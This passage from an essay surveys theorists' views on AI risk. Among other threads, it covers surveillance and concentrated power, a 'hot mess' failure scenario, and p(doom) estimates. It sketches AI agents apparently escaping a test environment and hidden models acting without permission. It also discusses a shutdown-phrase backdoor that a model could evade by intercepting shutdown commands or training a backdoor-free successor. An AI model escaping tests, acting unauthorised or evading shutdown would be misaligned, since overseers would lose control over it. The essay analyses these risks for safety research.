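His larger worry is therefore a government that no longer needs people to carry out its orders. He calls this a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority. These AI officials would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after the government's opponents. Rulers have the same advantage in AI-Dystopia, one of the five worlds. Barak now gives reasons to think this could happen in the United States. The laws that restrain government weren't written with AI's abilities in mind, such as identifying people from anonymous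 data or automating important decisions about people in bulk. Congress and the courts have been much slower to adopt AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check. The few people with access to the most advanced models could use them to gain power over everyone else.

Barak returned to surveillance several times in 2026. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he wrote that, if it were up to him, AI companies would focus on purely beneficial uses such as science, healthcare and education. His later post *All Watched Over* (2026) takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, whose line about people "all watched over by machines of loving grace" inspired the computer hobbyists of 1970s California.

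Barak thinks that relying on AI systems to have enough character to refuse to help with a power grab is doomed to fail. An AI in a classified system can't go home and read the news, so it would rarely know whether its task was part of one. He also doesn't want an "AI Snowden" deciding for itself to publish secrets, although he believes that Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties in America. He would rather give the overseers AI of their own. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents without missing the important one, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show it more than it would show any human inspector.

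An AI could also refuse to take part without leaking anything, as human officials sometimes do, and Barak's objections to an AI Snowden are much weaker against such a refusal. He expects that the armed forces and intelligence services would demand models that refuse less. He may be right, but then they would also have strong reason to keep the best monitors away from their overseers. His remedy depends on legislatures, courts and journalists, but he wrote in March that institutions were not rising to the challenge.

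Barak's preference for detection makes the problem harder, because detection requires monitoring what people ask AI systems to do. He proposes giving only AI monitors, not humans, access to users' data, with strict rules about what the monitors may report. Users' protection would then depend on those rules, which a government would change first if it wanted to find its opponents.

Barak's dislike of unelected power also sets him apart from Aaronson, who would gladly live under a benevolent superintelligence. Barak wrote that a future under the control of AI or of a small unelected group would not be good "even if we are materially well off". He also wrote that he doesn't want AIs to be dictators, benevolent or otherwise.

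Barak's views on relations between states are closer to mainstream American policy. He hopes the United States and China can both prosper, but thinks a world dominated by China under its present government would not be free. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its public is far more positive about AI. He thinks export controls can give America time, but that it also has to build more power plants, chips and data centres. Faster building could also intensify the race he fears elsewhere in the essay.

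### A disaster with no single cause

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with no single identifiable cause. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies keep what they have for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bans the general release of new models, so the most advanced ones serve only the companies' own research and national security. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do, and occasionally one acts in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side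 believes it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

This scenario doesn't require anyone to act maliciously and involves no AI takeover, so a forecaster who considered only misaligned AI would leave it out of their p(doom).

Barak's guess that a hot mess is the most likely kind of failure is probably right, but partly because he defines it so broadly, as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". His example is more informative than the label because each step is a reaction that some governments or companies would find sensible. The ban on new models is meant to make people safer, but it also leaves the public knowing less about AI and makes other countries more afraid.

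Barak thinks many safety measures reduce one risk while increasing another. Limiting who can use advanced AI makes misuse less likely but gives more power to the few who still have it. Making it widely available has the opposite effects. He doesn't think either extreme works, and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable dangers. In general, he wants companies to keep releasing their best models to the public, with strong safeguards and monitoring. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security or for building its own successor, its makers should be able to make it safe enough for everyone else. He concedes that opening a model to a billion users, some of whom will try to use it for harm, is a different kind of exposure.

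He has the same mixed feelings about a pause in AI development. He thinks the best reason for one is that alignment research could catch up. He is less convinced that governments would use the time well, since they reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and AI may look more like climate change until it is too late. Inspectors would struggle to tell alignment research from work on making models more capable, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from competitors, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the countries that already had nuclear weapons. In March 2026 he called a pause neither feasible nor practical. By July he thought a pause with reliable verification should be an option, and he wanted research on how to verify it.

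He has become less confident in governments, however. In January 2025 he cited the COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence that governments can act quickly and harshly when they must, which was one of his reasons for thinking that humanity could survive dangerous new technology. Fourteen months later he wrote that "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction". If the later view is right, surviving a hostile superintelligence would depend even more on the AI systems that defend us, and on people remembering to monitor those systems.

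## Moshe Vardi's view, and whether expertise in theory helps

Like Barak, Moshe Vardi worries more about what people will do with AI than about AI turning on them, but unlike Barak, he has given numerical estimates. In March 2026, Liron Shapira asked Vardi for his p(doom) in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, an episode of Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Vardi put the chance that humanity dies out by 2050 at less than 1%, and the chance of "being screwed" at 50%. Shapira's own estimate was also 50%, but for nearly everyone dying.

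### Why less than 1%

Vardi objected to the question. Doom could mean many things, he said, and he would rather ask whether humanity will still be here in a thousand years. If the economy grew by 2.1% a year for that long while the population rose tenfold to 100 billion, he said, everybody would be a billionaire, and a finite planet couldn't support them. He understated the result, since growth at that rate multiplies output about a billion times, which would give each person over a trillion dollars a year. He thinks we are doomed unless we learn to live in balance with nature, but that we might learn. He therefore considers p(doom) ill-defined, because it treats the future as already settled.

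A forecaster can include the chance that people change course, as Christiano did when he allowed for ordinary precautions. Vardi himself gave a figure after Shapira pressed him about 2050, though he said such numbers come "out of thin air".

His figure is low even though he accepts much of the case for worry. He regards the brain as a machine and can't think of anything people do that machines could never do. He would bet against AI surpassing people by 2030, partly because some researchers argue that language models lack a model of the world or a grasp of cause and effect, but he wouldn't bet against it happening by 2050. Even if he thought superhuman AI had only a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2050, his figure would imply less than a 3% risk of extinction if it arrives.

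Vardi is confident because he trusts people. He said we would have to be "incredible idiots" to let a technology run so far out of control. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. Launching a missile takes two people, states have negotiated treaties, and he knows of no hacker who has ever launched one. He also pointed out that AI systems so far have no desires. An agent that books flights does what its user asked and doesn't decide to get rich at the user's expense.

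Shapira wanted to separate whether AI could kill everyone from whether it would. He asked Vardi to imagine a hacker who breaks into data centres running millions of AI geniuses and types a command to kill all humans. Vardi answered that people wouldn't build a data centre that accepts such a command. When Shapira asked him to suppose that somebody had, Vardi objected that the scenario depended on a chain of conditions, and turned to climate change. He never said what would happen if the safeguards failed, so his estimate depends heavily on them working.

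The break-in at Hugging Face came four months later. As Vardi would expect, OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to complete their test and not acting on some desire of their own, but they still got out of the test environment. The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes AI look safer than it is. A missile does nothing until somebody launches it, while companies want AI agents to act all day with little supervision.

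Vardi's optimism rests on the record of human institutions, which a historian could judge as well as he can. His own research on verification might have supplied a better argument, but verification can prove that a system obeys a rule only once engineers have stated exactly what the rule forbids. Nobody has managed to state "harms no one" that exactly for a language model, and Vardi didn't claim that anyone would.

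During the conversation, Vardi added another route to catastrophe. He had always taken p(doom) to mean the probability that an AI decides to destroy humanity. Now he imagined tension growing between the United States and China, with AI in control of their nuclear forces and some human action setting off a war. He said he was revising his beliefs as he spoke. About ten minutes later he still put the risk of extinction below 1%, which makes sense if, as Shapira had argued, a nuclear war would leave survivors.

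Vardi compared small risks to driving 200 miles from Houston to Austin to give a talk for $10,000. He guessed that the chance of dying on the way is about one in a million, so he would go, but he wouldn't if it were 1%. He didn't say where between those two figures the danger from AI lies. In a population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a 0.9% chance means 72 million.

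### What "screwed" means

Vardi expects the next wave of automation to hit low-skill office work. The last one eliminated millions of manufacturing jobs, and he thinks blue-collar resentment explains much of today's American politics. He fears what will happen when office workers share that resentment. He links the Industrial Revolution, which people often cite to show that such upheavals end well, to the communist revolutions in Russia and China.

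He also worries about what people would do without work. About a decade ago he asked in print what humanity's purpose would be if machines could do everything we do. He doesn't believe everyone would write poetry, since working-age men without jobs often play video games. He argued that people are proud of the hard things they have done, and that nobody wants a robot to carry them up Kilimanjaro. He won't use AI to write, because he discovers what he thinks by writing. He worries that young people who always rely on AI may never learn to think hard, and that those with virtual friends may never learn to get along with real ones.

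His third fear is concentrated power. Vardi's reply to Nick Bostrom, who made the paperclip maximizer famous, is that large corporations already are paperclip maximizers. He argues that they are more intelligent than any individual, that they maximise profit, and that nobody has found a way to restrain them. He is much more afraid of a few very rich people using risky technology to get richer than of AI itself.

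Vardi did not define "screwed" or give a date for his 50% estimate. Some of these harms have already begun, so by a loose standard the probability is close to 100%. By a strict standard, such as the permanent ruin Christiano had in mind, it could be far below 50%. People would also disagree about which futures count as screwed. Aaronson said he would accept a world in which AI provides everything and people enjoy family, music and food. Vardi thinks a life without challenges is meaningless, so he might see the same world as screwed.

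Despite his low figure for extinction, Vardi signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Shapira that signing a statement doesn't mean he agrees with everything in it. He signed because profit alone drives AI development in the United States, without regulation, and because users waive the companies' liability whenever they click through a contract. He wants society to have a say in where the technology goes.

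That is an odd reason to sign a sentence about extinction, but he didn't need to apologise for it, because even a 0.5% chance of extinction is enough to make preventing it a priority. His explanation shows that signing the statement is weak evidence of a high p(doom).

### "A few thousand years"

Vardi has a decent record on narrower forecasts. In the early 2000s he chaired a study that found that moving programming jobs to India would not destroy the American software industry. In 2016, when a reporter asked whether work that needs emotion would stay human, he said, "Would you bet against sex robots?" Millions of people now talk to AI companions. Neither forecast required much mathematical logic. The first came from collecting facts about an industry, and the second from a belief that machines can eventually imitate anything people do and that lonely people will want them to.

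Aaronson's record is worse, as he readily admitted. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he argued that superintelligent AI within a century was possible but less likely than people commonly supposed. A commenter on *Aaronson on Singularity*, a blog post about his views, complained that he had given no justification for "centuries or even millenia".

In 2009 Aaronson discussed the subject with Yudkowsky on video, and volunteers later transcribed the conversation, as *New Transcript* (2013), from Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, announced. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Aaronson's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*, Yudkowsky asks how long it will take to build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and tells Aaronson to just spit out an estimate. Aaronson says that a few thousand years seems reasonable to him. He notes that researchers in the 1960s thought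 computer vision was a summer project for an undergraduate, but they were competing with a billion years of evolution. He adds that his "uncertainty is in the exponent", so it could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky replied that someone with no idea of the timescale should expect the work to take about as long again as it already had. AI research began in the 1950s, so that meant another 50 or 60 years. He admitted that the rule would still predict a long wait two days before success. Aaronson answered that he meant he couldn't choose between a thousand years and ten thousand. He wasn't including every possible power of ten, since nobody can spread 100% probability evenly over infinitely many of them.

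His choice of range mattered more than his uncertainty within it. If he had spread his belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 years, each factor of ten would have received a third of the probability. He would then have given AI a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century and about a 20% chance by 2050. Instead, he started his range at hundreds of years, which left out the first century.

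Yudkowsky then suggested that the number merely expressed how hard the problem felt, converted into years. Aaronson said this was basically correct. He was willing to use probabilities where he understood what the possibilities were, but not for everything, and he had named a number as a game. His 2% estimate from 2023 came with similar warnings.

Aaronson did better on how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky had written a fable in which nine people in a basement suddenly produce a superintelligence. Aaronson expected a global effort, with ant-level and frog-level AI along the way to serve as a warning. The AI of 2026 came from huge companies, after years of visible progress. But when a commenter on Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* asked him what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do within 20 years, he replied, "Write your comment." ChatGPT could do that about seven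 years before the 20 years were up.

In December 2023, after people on Twitter had dug up the 2009 conversation, Aaronson tried to work out what had gone wrong. He noted in his defence that Yudkowsky hadn't expected progress to come from simply making neural networks bigger, and hardly any experts had either. He still knew of no principle that would have let him predict this. In 2014 it had occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should make it vastly better, but he had assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

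He decided that his mistake had been to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. Saying "It might take thousands of years" was in practice a forecast that nothing much would happen, though it had sounded like an admission of ignorance. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. He concluded that nobody should use ignorance as an excuse to assume that things will stay roughly as they are.

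This lesson also applies to low estimates of extinction risk, including his own. Someone who can't say how a superintelligence would behave has no better grounds for estimating 2% than 20%. But the lesson doesn't support high estimates either, since "everyone dies" is also a specific forecast that needs reasons.

### When theory misleads

In the comments, Misha Belkin, who works on machine learning theory, wrote that specialists like him had done no better. Around 2010 they believed they had a fairly good grasp of how machines learn, and their theory implied that progress on this scale "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". They thought radically new methods might take 100 or even 1,000 years. He concluded that they had vastly overestimated both their understanding of statistical learning and the complexity of the human brain.

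Belkin didn't say which results he meant, but the best-known ones limit the gap between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones. Leaving out some details, the gap is at most about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the model is. With a million examples and a *d* of 10,000, the model should do at most about 10 percentage points worse on new examples. If *d* is 100 million, the limit is 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

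That second result leaves open whether the bigger model works. It is easily misread as a prediction that the model will fail, which is a mathematical version of Aaronson's mistake. Worst-case theorems cover every situation their assumptions allow, and the data people care about, such as human language, may be far easier than the worst case.

Theorists may now be tempted to make the opposite mistake. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers using the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of arithmetic steps needed to find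 the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Complexity theorists had long regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP.

People who see AI surpass them in their own field are good judges of what it can do there, but they are less reliable on what it will do elsewhere. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system that learns to write proofs gets a clear signal of success or failure. A system that tries to run a company or win a war gets a much later and less clear signal.

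### What theory supplies

Theorists are good at stating a claim precisely and testing whether it survives an opponent trying to break it. Cryptographers, for example, try to show that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can succeed, not just a typical one.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in October 2025, Aaronson gave the example of developers who might want to hide an emergency phrase in a model, such as ROSEBUD456, that makes it shut down if it starts killing people. The model must not be able to find the phrase by studying its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. Cryptographers would call such a backdoor undetectable if no program running in a reasonable time could do much better than guessing whether a model has one. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that anyone can build such backdoors into certain kinds of models if some well-known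 mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems in their paper.

The plan has a weakness, because a backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. The model could run inside a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor without the backdoor. Aaronson would like a definition of an unremovable backdoor, perhaps one that a model can remove only by losing useful abilities.

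The same mathematics implies that if a malicious developer plants the backdoor, even an inspector with full access to the weights could never rule out a hidden trigger. This helps in thinking about risk because it limits what any inspection can guarantee, but it gives no probability that anybody will plant a backdoor.

Christiano has posed another question of this kind, about a network with 40 yes-or-no inputs and 20 outputs. A combination of inputs is bad if it makes all 20 outputs negative. If the weights are random, each combination has about a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. There are about a trillion combinations, so about a million of them should be bad. A network with none would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has no bad combinations, there is a short piece of evidence that would convince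 a checker. Aaronson suspects that the explanation may often be hopelessly complicated.

Mathematicians could settle that disagreement with a proof. Nothing comparable could settle the same two men's disagreement about catastrophe.

Aaronson also admitted in the 2025 talk that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for AI safety. OpenAI had recruited him partly in the hope that famous theorems about how a weak but honest checker can force a powerful liar to tell the truth would help. But these theorems apply only to exact mathematical statements, which excludes claims like "this AI will be nice." He sees alignment largely as the question of whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so in situations unlike its training. Theorists can prove very little about that, though any estimate of the chance of an AI takeover depends heavily on it.

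Others still think theorists are worth recruiting. In August 2025 Geoffrey Irving announced, in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a conference to accompany a £15 million research fund. He said a core aim of both was to bring more experts in complexity theory and related fields into safety work. Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, presumably wants these experts to prove results rather than to forecast risk.

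### Money and other interests

Readers may wonder whether these people's jobs influence their estimates. Aaronson wrote in *On hope*, a June 2026 post in his *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, that friend after friend was becoming a millionaire or even a billionaire from startup equity. He had "scrupulously abstained" from it, mainly to protect his neutrality as a commentator. His commenters still called him a shill for the AI companies.

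He did spend two years on leave at OpenAI, and a three-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports his research group on theory and alignment. His time at OpenAI might give him a reason to play down the danger, but the grant gives him a reason to play it up, because alignment research would be hard to fund if nobody were worried.

Barak's interest is more direct, since OpenAI employs him. He has declared it, but readers still can't tell which way to correct for it, because an AI company benefits if the public thinks the risks are manageable and may also benefit if investors think its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous.

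Among the three who have given figures, those with closer ties to AI companies are less hopeful, the opposite of what we would expect if company money made people more optimistic. Vardi, who has never worked for an AI company as far as his biography shows, gives the lowest figure for extinction. Aaronson's is higher, and Christiano, who spent four years at OpenAI, gave 11% in 2023 for a takeover that kills most people. But the three figures don't refer to the same event, and three people would line up in one direction or the other a third of the time by chance. Barak, the only one of the four on OpenAI's staff today, sounds more hopeful than Christiano but hasn't given a figure.

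People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a team that tries to make it safe, so Christiano's worry may be more a cause of his career than a result of it.

Vardi has a professional interest, though not a financial one, in doubting that language models will match people by 2030. He has spent nearly 50 years on automated reasoning, which is what many people meant by AI before the term came to mean language models. He is also uneasy about his part in the field. When people ask what he is working on, he says that his left brain does research in artificial intelligence while his right brain yells, "What are you doing?"
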